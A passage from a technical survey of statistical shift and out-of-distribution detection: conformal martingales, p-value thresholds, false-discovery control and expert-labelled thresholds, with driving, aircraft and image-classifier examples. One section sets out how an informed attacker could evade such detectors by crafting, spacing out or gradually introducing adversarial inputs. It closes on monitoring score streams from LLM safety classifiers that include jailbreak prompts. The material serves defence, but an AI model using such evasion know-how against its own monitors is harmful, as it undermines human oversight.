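Cai and Koutsoukos recognised in 2020 that a martingale computed over a whole drive would keep growing on normal video. They argue that a short window avoids this if frames arrive much faster than the scene changes. Consecutive frames then differ mainly because of random disturbances and noise, so their order carries almost no information and the detector can treat them as exchangeable.

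The argument shows at most that the frames are exchangeable with each other, but the p-values also compare them with the reference sample, which contains many different scenes. If the window shows one hard-to-encode lorry, all N frames get similar high scores and similar small p-values. A faster camera worsens this problem by making the frames more alike.

A window limits how long an odd scene can affect the detector. In one normal episode, the autoencoder could not accurately reconstruct a speed-limit sign, and its detector's value rose about five seconds into the run, then fell once the car had passed the sign. The distance detector reacted less.

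In 2021, Cai and colleagues dealt with such signs by weighting each pixel's error by how much that pixel influences the distance estimate, so a badly reconstructed sign matters less if the estimate does not depend on it. In the 2022 version, Cai and Koutsoukos advise choosing the window length from the scores' autocorrelation, or how strongly each score resembles earlier ones. They add that even then the p-values may be neither independent nor uniform.

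### Later tests on driving video

In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) tested the autoencoder detector in other weather. They recorded drives in CARLA on clear days, then used image-editing software to add gradually intensifying fog, snow or darkness. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors on windows of 16 frames. The β-autoencoder is a variant of the variational autoencoder, and the optical-flow detector measures how pixels move between frames.

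| Change | Autoencoder martingale | β-autoencoder | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.520 | 0.410 | 0.861 | 0.997 |
| Snow | 0.532 | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| Night | 0.509 | 0.956 | 0.751 | 0.989 |

The autoencoder martingale did barely better than chance, so its success with simulated rain did not carry over to other conditions. It may have failed in fog and darkness because both remove fine detail, which makes an image easier to reconstruct. Kaur and colleagues were testing it as a competitor to their own method and had only 20 drives for training, so a more carefully tuned version might have done better.

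Frame-by-frame scores also did poorly when the camera froze on one picture, because each frame looked normal and only the lack of motion was strange. CODiT is designed for such cases. It takes a window of 16 frames and either leaves it unchanged or alters its timing, for example by reversing, shuffling or speeding it up. A network then predicts which change, if any, was made to the window, and the score is the prediction error. A frozen clip looks the same forwards, backwards and shuffled, so the network cannot distinguish these changes.

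To avoid a correlated reference sample, Kaur and colleagues take only one window from each recorded drive. They repeat the guessing with 20 random changes and merge the 20 p-values with Fisher's method. Their proof treats these p-values as independent, although all 20 come from the same window, just as the autoencoder's N p-values all come from one frame. If the 20 p-values were identical, a test at the 5% level would flag every window with a p-value below about 0.25, which is about a quarter of normal windows. The real dependence may be much weaker, since the average false-detection rate matched the chosen level in a check with five p-values per window. Kaur and colleagues also state that their guarantee covers only a single window, and that a guarantee for a sequence would require a new reference sample for every window.

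### Recency prediction with one image per episode

Luo and colleagues handle correlation in their method, recency prediction, by using only one random image from each episode. In their aircraft simulation, an episode is one taxi run of about 30 images. They discard the rest because several unusual images from the same run may be no more informative than one.

1. Divide the existing images at random into a held-back set and a training set, and split the training set into older and more recent images.
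2. Train a small network to tell which image in a mixed pair is the more recent.
3. After each new episode, pair its image with a random held-back image and let the network guess. A correct guess multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54.
4. Add the new image to the recent set, update the network and wait for the next episode.

The updates let the network learn a kind of shift that did not occur in its training data, but the size of the bet limits how weak a shift the test can detect. The expected log factor is positive only if more than 62% of guesses are correct, so a shift that lets the network guess correctly 60% of the time will usually go undetected. With the milder factors of 1.2 and 0.8, the martingale would grow slowly under such a shift.

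The paper's proof has a gap because it assumes only that the guesses are exchangeable and right half the time. If there were a one-half chance that every guess was right and a one-half chance that every guess was wrong, the guesses would meet both conditions, but the wealth would pass the threshold of 100 in half of all runs. The bound holds if each guess is right with probability one half given everything that came before. Using each held-back image only once ensures this, provided the episodes are exchangeable. Choosing held-back images at random with repeats brings back the dependence that comes from reusing a reference sample.

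In 300 simulated runs without a shift, each with 200 new episodes, the method raised two false alarms, a rate of 0.67%, below the limit of 1%.

Luo and colleagues compared recency prediction with the conformal martingale of Vovk and colleagues, using the distance to the nearest earlier image as the score. They measured this distance once on raw pixels and once on features from a pre-trained network. The table gives the average number of new images before the alarm, with the share of missed shifts in brackets. The averages exclude missed shifts, which makes the two conformal methods look better than they are.

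| Shift | Recency prediction | Conformal, features | Conformal, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft camera, day to night | 14.5 (0%) | 37.4 (1%) | 161.2 (34%) |
| 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100 | 68.8 (0%) | 195.7 (15%) | 125.1 (32%) |
| 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10 | 59.4 (0%) | 79.0 (3%) | 128.0 (20%) |

The paper reports detection up to 11 times faster than earlier work. That speedup is from the aircraft test, in a comparison with raw pixels, and it falls to 2.6 times with learned features. Recency prediction can be slower on subtle corruptions. On JPEG-compressed CIFAR-10 images, it needed 316 images to detect the change, while the conformal martingale with features needed 36.

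In the aircraft simulation, a vision-based controller consistently failed to follow the runway after about 6:20 pm. Recency prediction raised its alarm at 5:12 pm on average, the conformal martingale with features at 5:30 pm, and the version with pixels at 7:25 pm.

The team also tested a robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and steers towards a docking target. After each run, they covered a little more of the target with white strips. Recency prediction raised an alarm at run 21, and the robot first failed at run 30. Neither conformal martingale had raised an alarm before that failure. This was a single sequence of runs, so it shows that an early warning is possible but not how reliable it is.

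Episodes can still be correlated when only one image is taken from each. Flights on the same afternoon share the weather and the light, and if a monitor starts each morning, its images will change in a similar way every evening. The simulations partly avoided this problem by varying the weather and starting positions from run to run. An operator would have to include all the usual conditions in the reference data and check that neighbouring episodes are not too alike.

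### Null hypotheses that allow correlation

A test martingale does not need independent observations, because each bet only has to be fair given the past. It can test a null hypothesis about the next observation given the past, which can be true even when the stream is strongly correlated.

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) uses this property to monitor a robot's state estimates. Its data are 500 consecutive outputs, and neighbouring outputs are based on much the same information. Under the null hypothesis, the true value falls inside the robot's predicted range with the stated probability, whatever happened before. A martingale test of this hypothesis can use every output, without skipping some to reduce the correlation. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies the same kind of test to control systems with random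 disturbances.

For video, Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, monitor programs that follow an object from frame to frame. Let Qₜ be the tracking quality in frame t, between 0 and 1, and let c be the lowest acceptable level. Under the null hypothesis, the expected quality given the past never falls below c. The wealth is multiplied in each frame by

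1 + λₜ(c − Qₜ),

where the bet size λₜ ≥ 0 depends only on earlier frames. Under the null hypothesis the expected factor is at most 1, even if the frames are nearly identical.

They tested two trackers on 50 videos from each of four collections, repeating every video 50 times with slight random noise. They set α = 0.1, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 10% throughout. Average delays ranged from about 21 to 57 frames on three of the collections. On the fourth, LaSOT, they ranged from 102 to 178 frames, or roughly three to six seconds. Objects in LaSOT move more slowly, and tracking quality declines gradually.

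These figures depend on the object's true position in every frame, which a deployed tracker does not have. Without it, the test has to use the tracker's own confidence, which can stay high after the tracker has switched to the wrong object. In a video of a sheep, one such confidence measure never fell enough to raise an alarm.

The method also differs from OOD detection in that it tests for a drop in performance rather than a change in the inputs. One could bet in the same way on an OOD score, with the null hypothesis that its expected value given the past never exceeds a limit. But a road sign visible in one frame will probably be visible in the next, so even a harmless sign that raises the score could push its expected value above the limit for a second. The operator would have to set the limit high enough to allow for such scenes, and the test would then miss weaker shifts.

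### Adversarial images and informed attackers

An adversarial image contains a small, deliberate change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give a wrong answer. In their 2020 follow-up, Cai and colleagues altered the braking system's camera images so that it would report a distance near 100 metres even when it was close to the stopped car. They trained the autoencoder together with the distance estimator, so that a false distance also affects the rebuilt image. Their detector found the attacks after a short delay. They note that an attacker may not be able to make such pixel-level changes in the physical world.

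In *Detect Adversarial Examples with Exchangeability Martingale*, Dong, Bresson and Boström (2025) apply a conformal test martingale to sequences of images. They compute scores from a network's feature vectors. To make the scores more sensitive, they add information about which parts of the image influence the output and how many directions the data vary in locally. They report efficient detection of three standard attacks: FGSM, which changes an image in a single step; PGD, which takes many small steps; and CW, which searches for a very small change that still fools the network.

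The approach relies on adversarial images making the sequence non-exchangeable. If the reference set grows with the sequence and does not start with clean data, the detector can therefore miss an attack on every image, as it can miss any shift present from the start.

An attacker who knows the detector has several further options, the first of which is to choose changes that fool the network while keeping the OOD score low. If the scores keep their usual distribution, no bet on them can reveal the attack. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) note that attacks aimed at both a network and its defence have defeated other defences, and that few researchers have studied physical versions of such attacks.

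An attacker can also space out the adversarial images. With the power bet at ε = 0.5, an image with a p-value of 0.001 multiplies the wealth by 16, but 19 normal images typically shrink it to about 3% of its value, so the wealth tends to fall if one image in 20 is adversarial. Bets that multiply the wealth by more for very small p-values could detect this pattern, but a single misread image may be enough to cause a crash.

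The attacker can also contaminate a growing reference by starting with mildly unusual images and gradually making them more unusual. A fixed reference prevents this. With either kind of reference, the attacker can still cause nuisance alarms deliberately. In the painted-line test, 36 of the 105 patterns caused an alarm without a crash, and an operator who sees many such alarms may start to ignore them.

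Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an unconstrained adversary can always find a shift that evades a given detector, but they consider such shifts unlikely in practice. That assumption is reasonable for fading light or a loose camera, which do not adapt to the detector, but poor for a system that someone has a reason to attack.

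## Flagging individual inputs with error guarantees

A martingale alarm does not identify which inputs are foreign, and a single foreign input may not trigger one. A hospital that receives one brain scan showing a disease absent from the training data needs that scan flagged. Score thresholds can flag individual inputs, and several methods add a guarantee about how often the flags are wrong.

### A threshold with a known error rate

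The simplest method computes a conformal p-value for each input from a fixed reference sample and flags the input if the p-value is at most ε. On average over reference samples, this flags a normal input with probability at most ε. The guarantee requires only that the input is exchangeable with the reference sample. It therefore holds for each frame of a video even if neighbouring frames are nearly identical, though the false flags will then come in clusters.

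The method is still a score threshold. With 999 reference scores, ε = 0.05 and conservative p-values, it flags every input that scores above the 50th-highest reference score. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000, so the method can't flag any input when ε is below 0.001.

For a particular reference sample of size n, the false-positive rate can be higher or lower than ε. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)ε rounded down. At ε = 0.05, the middle 95% of reference samples have false-positive rates between about 3.7% and 6.4% if n is 999, and between about 1.7% and 10% if n is 99. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, tested this result on 530,000 spare images of house numbers. They split the images into 53 reference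 samples of 10,000 and measured each sample's false-positive rate on the remaining images. The rates closely matched the Beta distribution.

Bates and colleagues correct for an unlucky reference sample by raising the p-values. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of reference sample, flagging inputs with corrected p-values of at most t gives a false-positive rate of at most t, for every t at once. One version adds the error margin from the DKW inequality to each p-value. With 999 reference scores and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.039, so an input is flagged at the 5% level only if at most 11 reference scores are as high as its own, compared with 49 without the correction. Novello and colleagues found that another version, which sets the correction by simulation, gives tighter bounds.

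An operator who needs only one threshold can use the Beta distribution directly. With 999 reference scores, moving the threshold from the 50th-highest score to the 41st-highest keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of reference samples. The full correction is more conservative because it lets the operator change the threshold after seeing the data.

None of these guarantees limits the number of missed OOD inputs. Even a detector that assigns random scores satisfies them all, and at the 5% level it would miss about 95% of OOD inputs.

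### AUROC with a safety margin

The same sampling error affects published AUROC values, because researchers estimate the false-positive rate at each threshold from a limited number of test images. Novello and colleagues replace each estimate with the upper bound of Bates and colleagues and recompute the AUROC. The table gives some of their results with δ = 0.01 for near-OOD images and a small classifier, ResNet-18.

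| Score | CIFAR-10: ordinary AUROC | CIFAR-10: corrected | ImageNet-200: ordinary AUROC | ImageNet-200: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.907 | 0.897 | 0.818 | 0.803 |
| MSP | 0.877 | 0.866 | 0.833 | 0.819 |
| Energy | 0.869 | 0.859 | 0.826 | 0.811 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.867 | 0.855 | 0.625 | 0.607 |

The correction makes a detector's reported performance one or two percentage points worse, which is often more than the gap between competing detectors. Those gaps can still be meaningful, because two detectors tested on the same images share much of the sampling error. The corrected value is more useful to someone who must certify a single detector and wants a cautious estimate.

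The correction applies only to the in-distribution images. The share of OOD images caught at each threshold is an uncorrected estimate from one test set, and a different kind of OOD input can change it by far more than two percentage points.

### Several scores for one input

Because no score works best on every kind of OOD input, some methods compute several for each input. Adding the scores together can hide a shift. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two independent, normally distributed scores. If an OOD input raises the mean of one score by one standard deviation and lowers the other by the same amount, the distribution of their sum does not change. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a detector that uses the sum therefore catches only 5% of such inputs, while one that tests each score separately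 catches about 17%. If both means rise by that amount, the detector that uses the sum catches more, about 41% compared with 32%.

Magesh and colleagues compute one conformal p-value for each of K scores and sort them from smallest to largest. They flag the input if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most

αi / (K × C), with C = (1 + ε) × (1 + ½ + … + 1/K).

This is a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once. The sum of fractions in C allows for any dependence between the scores, which all come from the same input. The factor 1 + ε, where ε is here a separate safety setting, allows for a reference sample that is unrepresentative by chance. If the reference sample is large enough, the false-positive rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample.

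Allowing for dependence makes the procedure much stricter. With 11 scores, the sum of fractions is about 3, so a single unusual score needs a p-value about three times smaller than under the simpler rule of testing each score at level α/11. The procedure is more lenient than that rule only when at least four scores are unusual together.

In tests by Magesh and colleagues with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the combination of 11 scores detected 97.0% to 98.0% of images from four OOD datasets at a false-positive rate of 10%, compared with 73.2% to 81.2% for the energy score alone. The reference images came from the CIFAR-10 training set, which the pre-trained network had probably seen, so the formal guarantee may not apply to these runs. Magesh and colleagues also state that no theory can guarantee a detection rate without prior information about the possible OOD inputs.

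Treating the combined value as a new score and ranking it against the combined values of reference inputs removes the need to allow for dependence. Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) do this in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* for image classifiers whose layers each consist of many channels, or maps of where a feature appears in the image.

1. Take the largest value in each channel and turn it into a p-value.
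2. Combine the p-values within each layer using Simes' test, which multiplies the i-th smallest of m p-values by m/i and takes the lowest result. It responds well when only a few channels are unusual.
3. Turn each layer's result into a p-value and combine the layers with Fisher's method, which responds well when many layers are slightly unusual.
4. Rank the final value against those of held-out images.

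Simes' and Fisher's formulas normally require assumptions about how the p-values depend on each other. Here those assumptions do not matter for validity, because step 4 uses only the rank of the final value.

Across 18 combinations of networks and datasets, the method detected an average of 96.4% of OOD images at a false-positive rate of 5%. The best single-layer version detected 64.7%. To make these results comparable with earlier work, Haroush and colleagues estimated the normal distributions from training images, which voids the guarantee. They report similar results with held-out images.

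The method compares an input only with reference images of the class that the classifier predicts, so a wrong prediction selects the wrong reference images. If the classifier is 95% accurate and α is 5%, the proven limit on the false positive rate is 0.95 × 5% + 5% = 9.75%. Comparing the input with every class and using the largest p-value restores the 5% limit but leads to fewer detections.

*iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) combines evidence from several transformed copies of one image. It trains a network to identify the rotation, scaling or distortion applied to an image, assuming that the network will do this worse on unfamiliar images. The detector applies several random transformations to the input and adds up the network's errors. It then ranks the total against totals for reference images, each with its own random transformations. The error guarantee holds however the copies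 of an image depend on each other, because they produce only one p-value. CODiT lacks this protection because it merges 20 p-values per window.

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and a false-positive rate of 10%, the detector caught 84.1% of house-number images using one transformation and 93.8% using five. It caught only 43.8% and 48.7% of CIFAR-100 images, and still missed nearly half of them with 20 transformations. Adding transformations reduces the noise in a score but does not help much if the score barely separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images.

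### Limiting the share of flags that are false

When OOD inputs are rare, most flags can be false even at a low false-positive rate. If each flag leads to an expensive check, such as a call to a bank customer about a suspicious payment, an operator may prefer to limit the false discovery rate. This rate is the expected share of flagged inputs that are normal, counting the share as zero if there are no flags.

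For a batch of m inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most αi/m and flags the inputs with the i smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below α on average over reference samples, even though all the p-values are computed from the same reference sample.

However, the procedure can miss an isolated OOD input, no matter how strange it is. With 1,000 inputs, α = 0.1 and 999 reference scores, an input flagged alone would need a p-value of at most 0.0001, but the smallest possible value is 0.001. At least ten inputs must therefore have very small p-values before any is flagged. To flag a single truck among 1,000 pictures of pets, the operator would need at least 9,999 reference images.

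E-values provide similar control under any form of dependence. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) describes an e-value based on a cut-off T. If the new score is below T, its e-value is 0. Otherwise it is

e = (n + 1) / (1 + number of reference scores that are at least T).

If nine of 999 reference scores reach the cut-off, a new score that also reaches it gets an e-value of 1,000/10 = 100. Suppose the cut-off is fixed in advance and k of the n + 1 scores (n reference scores and the new one) reach it. Under the null hypothesis, the new score is among those k with probability k/(n + 1). Its e-value is (n + 1)/k if it is and 0 otherwise, so the expected value is 1 (or 0 if k = 0).

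An average of e-values is also an e-value, so an operator can split the in-distribution data into training and reference parts in several ways and average the resulting e-values. The flags then depend less on one arbitrary split.

In a live stream, the detector has to decide about each input before it sees the next. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* credits Xu and Ramdas with starting the use of e-values for this problem in 2024. A simple rule divides a budget of 1 into shares γ₁, γ₂, … and flags input t if

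eₜ ≥ 1 / (α × γₜ × (Dₜ₋₁ + 1)),

where Dₜ₋₁ is the number of earlier flags. The proof takes only a few steps.

1. Suppose there have been D flags so far. Each false flag adds 1/D to the share of flags that are false.
2. If input t got a flag, D is at least Dₜ₋₁ + 1, so a false flag there adds at most 1/(Dₜ₋₁ + 1). By the rule, this is at most α × γₜ × eₜ.
3. The expected value of eₜ for a normal input is at most 1. The expected share of false flags is therefore at most α × (γ₁ + γ₂ + …) = α.

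The proof does not require the inputs or their e-values to be independent. The rule can therefore use a single fixed reference sample and correlated video frames, provided each normal frame's e-value has an expected value of at most 1.

If the stream contains no OOD inputs, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of ever raising a flag. The rule therefore also limits the probability of any false alarm in such a stream to α, which requires high e-value thresholds. However the shares are assigned, at least one of the first 1,000 inputs has a share of 1/1,000 or less. With α = 0.1 and no earlier flags, that input needs an e-value of at least 10,000 to be flagged, which again requires at least 9,999 reference scores.

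Recent work tries to reduce this drawback. *e-GAI* (2025) adapts e-values to generalised alpha-investing, in which each flag restores part of the error budget. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) lists streaming anomaly detection as one of its main applications. Such methods are most promising when OOD inputs are fairly common. A detector that never flags anything has a false discovery rate of zero, so a guarantee on that rate does not limit how many OOD inputs are missed.

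### Experts who set the threshold

To limit missed OOD inputs directly, a detector needs information about the OOD inputs it actually receives. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) get this information from experts who label inputs during deployment. They aim to limit the miss rate, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal. They call this the false-positive rate because they count in-distribution inputs as positive.

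1. At first, send every input to an expert.
2. Later, send the expert every flagged input and a random share p of the accepted ones. In the experiments, p is 20%.
3. Estimate the miss rate for each possible threshold from the OOD inputs that experts have found. An OOD input that turned up in the random checks counts 1/p times, because it stands for others that nobody checked.
4. Add a safety margin to each estimate and choose the highest threshold for which the total is at most α.

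Suppose experts have found 100 OOD inputs among the flagged inputs and three in the random checks, with the threshold unchanged. The three count as 15, so the estimated miss rate at that threshold is 15/115, or 13%. With α = 5%, the detector has to lower its threshold and flag more inputs.

The experts' labels depend on earlier thresholds, which depend on earlier labels, so standard error margins for independent data do not apply. The running sum of the weighted errors is still a martingale, because each error has an expected value of zero given the past. Vishwakarma and colleagues use a bound on how far such a martingale can move from zero. Once experts have found enough OOD inputs, the resulting error margin holds for all times and thresholds at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the detector can update its threshold after every label.

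The margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of OOD inputs found. In simulations with α = 5%, experts had to find about 354 OOD inputs before the detector could accept its first input. The table shows how long this took and how long the miss rate took to come within two percentage points of the 5% limit.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Inputs before the detector accepts any | Inputs until the miss rate is within two points of the limit |
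|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 70,559 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 39,864 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 26,435 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 9,004 |

If only one input in 1,000 were OOD, experts would have to label about 354,000 inputs before the detector could save them any work.

These times also rely on a smaller margin than the theorem gives. Vishwakarma and colleagues chose the smaller margin's constants by simulating coin tosses so that it failed less than 5% of the time. With the proven margin, a grid of 1,000 thresholds and their setting of δ = 0.2, experts would first have to find about 16,600 OOD inputs, 50 times as many as with the smaller margin. The miss rate stayed at or below 5% in the experiments without a shift, which is evidence for the practical version, but the theorem does not cover that version.

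The guarantee also assumes that the mix of OOD inputs stays the same. Changes in the normal inputs do not affect the miss rate, though they can cause more false flags. If a new kind of OOD input appears and the detector accepts it, only the random checks can reveal it. If the new kind makes up one input in 1,000 and p = 20%, an expert sees one about every 5,000 inputs.

To react faster, the detector can estimate the miss rate from only the most recent OOD inputs and send everything to the experts again when the estimate clearly exceeds α. A short window shows a change sooner but keeps the safety margin wide, so the detector flags more normal inputs than necessary. The miss rate can still exceed α before the detector responds to the change.

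Even without a change, the limit applies to OOD inputs as a whole, not to each kind. If one disease accounts for 5% of OOD scans, the detector could miss every case of it and still meet a 5% limit by catching everything else. A hospital that cares about a specific disease would need a separate estimate for it, with enough labelled cases to make the margin small.

### Updating the score as well

When the score is weak, a safe threshold sends many normal inputs to the experts. In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) therefore also use the experts' labels to improve the score. They train a small network on the classifier's features to separate the OOD inputs found so far from stored in-distribution data. They retrain it after every 100 new OOD inputs at first and less often later. A new score replaces the old one only if it accepts clearly more normal inputs at its safe threshold.

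The experiments used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, a stream in which 20% of inputs were OOD, and a miss-rate limit of 5%. The OOD images came from CIFAR-100 or from a mixture of three similar datasets. A fixed threshold that accepts 95% of normal images had a very high miss rate. Both adaptive methods kept the miss rate below 5%. With the energy score as the starting point, updating the score raised the share of normal images accepted by more than 40% compared with updating only the threshold. The gain came late in the run because updating the score requires a wider margin, and therefore more labels, before the detector can accept anything.

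Learning from past OOD inputs can make the detector worse on new kinds of OOD input. Halfway through one stream, the OOD images changed from Places365, a collection of scenes, to CIFAR-100. The miss rate with the updated score initially exceeded its limit by more than with a fixed score, because the updated score had specialised in recognising scenes. As labels for the new images arrived, the updated score recovered and again accepted more normal images than the fixed score.

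The proof covers a more careful version of the method than the one used in the experiments. In that version, the detector estimates a new score's miss rate only from inputs that arrived after training, and it keeps using the old score until the new one has a safe threshold. The experiments used the same OOD inputs to train the score and to estimate its miss rate, which can make the estimate too low. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as empirical evidence for the version they tested.

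Both methods also assume that the experts' labels are correct. If an expert labels a foreign scan as normal, that scan is left out of the estimated miss rate. If experts regularly overlook the same disease, the detector can learn to accept scans that show it while the estimated miss rate stays below 5%.

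## How martingale tests compare with score thresholds

A martingale needs a score to bet on, so it runs on top of a score-based detector. A threshold on the p-value tests each input separately, while a martingale accumulates evidence across inputs. An operator can run both on the same p-values with almost no extra computation. The package in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* does this by also feeding its martingales the p-values that show "which observations look unusual".

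A threshold is an extreme bet. Suppose a gambler stakes everything on the next p-value being at most 0.05. At fair odds, a win multiplies the money by 20 and a loss leaves nothing. With α = 0.05, a win raises the alarm at once and a loss ends the game, so this is an ordinary test of one input at the 5% level. A threshold detector makes this bet with fresh money on every input, so its false flags add up. A martingale test gets only one unit of money at the start, so it stakes less on each input and usually needs several inputs to raise an alarm.

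### From AUROC to detection delay

AUROC determines how much a linear bet can earn from a shift. Assume that the reference sample is so large that the distribution of normal scores is known, and that there are no ties. The p-value of an input is then the probability that a random normal input scores higher. Averaged over shifted inputs, this is the probability that a random normal input scores higher than a random shifted one, which is 1 − AUROC. The linear bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + η(½ − p), so its expected gain per unit of η is

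½ − (1 − AUROC) = AUROC − ½.

The signal in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* is P(Y ≤ X) − ½, where Y is a reference score and X is a shifted score.

The growth rate and delay given earlier for small linear bets follow in three steps.

1. Write δ for AUROC − ½. For small x, log(1 + x) is about x − x²/2. Here x = η(½ − p), which has mean ηδ. Its mean square is about η²/12 if the p-values are still close to uniform.
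2. The log-wealth therefore grows by about ηδ − η²/24 per input. The best bet is η = 12δ, which gives growth of 6δ².
3. The alarm at α = 0.05 requires a log-wealth of log 20, or about 3. This takes roughly 3/(6δ²) = 1/(2δ²) inputs.

With an AUROC of 0.55, δ is 0.05 and the alarm takes about 200 inputs. The same score is nearly useless for judging a single input. If the scores are Gaussian, a threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs flags only 7.1% of shifted ones. The linear bet is close to optimal here, since even a gambler who knew both distributions would need about 190 inputs.

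The figure of 200 is an average with a wide spread. If the log-wealth moves like a random walk with normally distributed steps, half the alarms come within about 150 inputs, but one in 20 takes more than 500.

Operators who have the scores should run the martingale on them, because reducing each score to a flag discards much of the evidence. A martingale that bets only on whether each input passed the 5% threshold can still detect the rise in the flag rate from 5% to 7.1%, but it needs about 700 inputs.

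A finite reference sample must also be large enough. Kuang and Xia prove a limit for normally distributed scores, which implies that a distribution-free monitor needs at least about 340 reference scores to detect this shift with 95% probability. Their guarantee for linear bets gives a delay proportional to 1/δ², as in the calculation above, apart from a logarithmic factor. It requires a reference sample of at least the same order as the delay.

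A good score helps a linear bet only to a limited extent, because each input can at most double the wealth, which happens when η = 2 and the p-value is 0. Starting from a wealth of 1, four such inputs bring it to 16 and a fifth to 32, so an alarm needs at least five inputs, however good the score. With an AUROC of 0.95 and a fully shifted stream, it usually takes five or six. The power bet with ε = 0.5 has no upper limit on its factor, so a single p-value of 1/1,600 is enough to raise an alarm from a wealth of 1. A conservative p-value can be that small only with at least 1,599 reference scores.

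AUROC fully summarizes performance only for small linear bets. If scores are normally distributed and only their standard deviation doubles, the AUROC is 0.5 and a linear bet gains nothing, but a threshold that flags 5% of in-distribution inputs flags about one in five of the shifted ones. A linear bet with a negative η gains as much from an AUROC of 0.45 as one with a positive η of the same size gains from 0.55, while at 0.45 a detector that flags only high scores typically flags fewer shifted inputs than in-distribution ones.

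### When one input in a hundred is foreign

If each input independently has a 1% chance of being foreign and the AUROC is 0.95, the average signal per input is 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045. The linear bet then needs about 1/(2 × 0.0045²), or 25,000 inputs, to raise an alarm, and about 250 of them are foreign. The best η is only 0.054, so even the most unusual input raises the wealth by less than 3%. With a perfect score, the delay would still be about 20,000 inputs.

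The linear bet does badly because it spreads its stakes over all p-values, while foreign inputs affect only the smallest ones. A bet on the lowest 1% of p-values, where we assume foreign inputs always land, suits this stream better.

1. Normal inputs also land there 1% of the time. The total share is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199, compared with 0.01 on an unchanged stream.
2. The best factors are the ratios of these probabilities, 0.0199/0.01 = 1.99 for a p-value in the lowest 1% and 0.9801/0.99 = 0.99 for any other.
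3. The log-wealth grows by 0.0199 × log 1.99 + 0.9801 × log 0.99 = 0.00384 per input on average.
4. The alarm takes about 3/0.00384 = 780 inputs, of which about eight are foreign.

The assumption in this example is strong, since it implies an AUROC of at least 0.99. If the scores are normally distributed with an AUROC of 0.95, only half of the foreign inputs fall in the lowest 1%, and the delay rises to about 2,800. The table compares the two bets, assuming normally distributed scores in the first two rows and foreign p-values spread evenly over the lowest 1% in the last.

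| Stream | Delay, linear bet | Delay, bet on the lowest 1% | Foreign inputs flagged by a threshold at the lowest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs shifted, AUROC 0.55 | 200 | 2,050 | 1.6% |
| 1% foreign, AUROC 0.95 | 25,000 | 2,800 | 50% |
| 1% foreign, all in the lowest 1% | 20,000 | 780 | 100% |

Each bet is about ten times slower than the other on the kind of stream it does not suit. An operator who does not know which kind to expect can split the starting money equally between the two bets. The better bet then has to multiply its share by 40 instead of 20, which lengthens its delay by about 23%.

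A threshold at the lowest 1% of scores flags each foreign input in the last row as soon as it arrives, but it also flags 1% of normal inputs. Over 780 inputs, it produces about eight correct flags and eight false ones, and the operator learns which inputs to look at. The martingale raises one alarm that doesn't identify the foreign inputs, but the chance that it ever raises an alarm on an unchanged stream is at most 5%.

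For a fairer comparison, we can hold the threshold detector to a similar standard, such as a 5% chance of any false flag in 10,000 normal inputs. It must then test each input at a level of 0.000005. In the stream with 1% foreign inputs and an AUROC of 0.95, it catches 1.8% of the foreign inputs, and its first correct flag comes after about 5,500 inputs on average. That is twice as long as the tail bet takes, but much shorter than the linear bet takes. In the stream with an AUROC of 0.55, the detector has only an 11% chance of raising any flag within 10,000 inputs.

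These delays are all optimistic for the martingale because they assume that the gambler knows the best bet size, the shift is present from the first input, and the normal distribution is known. The last assumption matters most when foreign inputs are rare. With n reference scores, the average p-value of normal inputs is typically off by 1/√(12n), and this error is smaller than a signal of 0.0045 only when n exceeds about 4,100.

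### A comparison on safety classifiers

Few experiments run a martingale and a simpler monitor on the same stream. *ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift* (2024) describes earlier results for conformal martingales as comparable with those of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. The most detailed recent comparison is in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), which monitored four classifiers that score the prompts users send to a language model for harmful content. Two are small text classifiers based on the DeBERTa network, and the other two are language models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion).

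Each stream consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The monitors received only the classifier's score for each prompt. Because most of the new prompts were harmful, even a perfect classifier would have caused an alarm. The experiment therefore measures how fast a monitor detects a change in scores, and Leong states that it does not measure loss of classifier accuracy.

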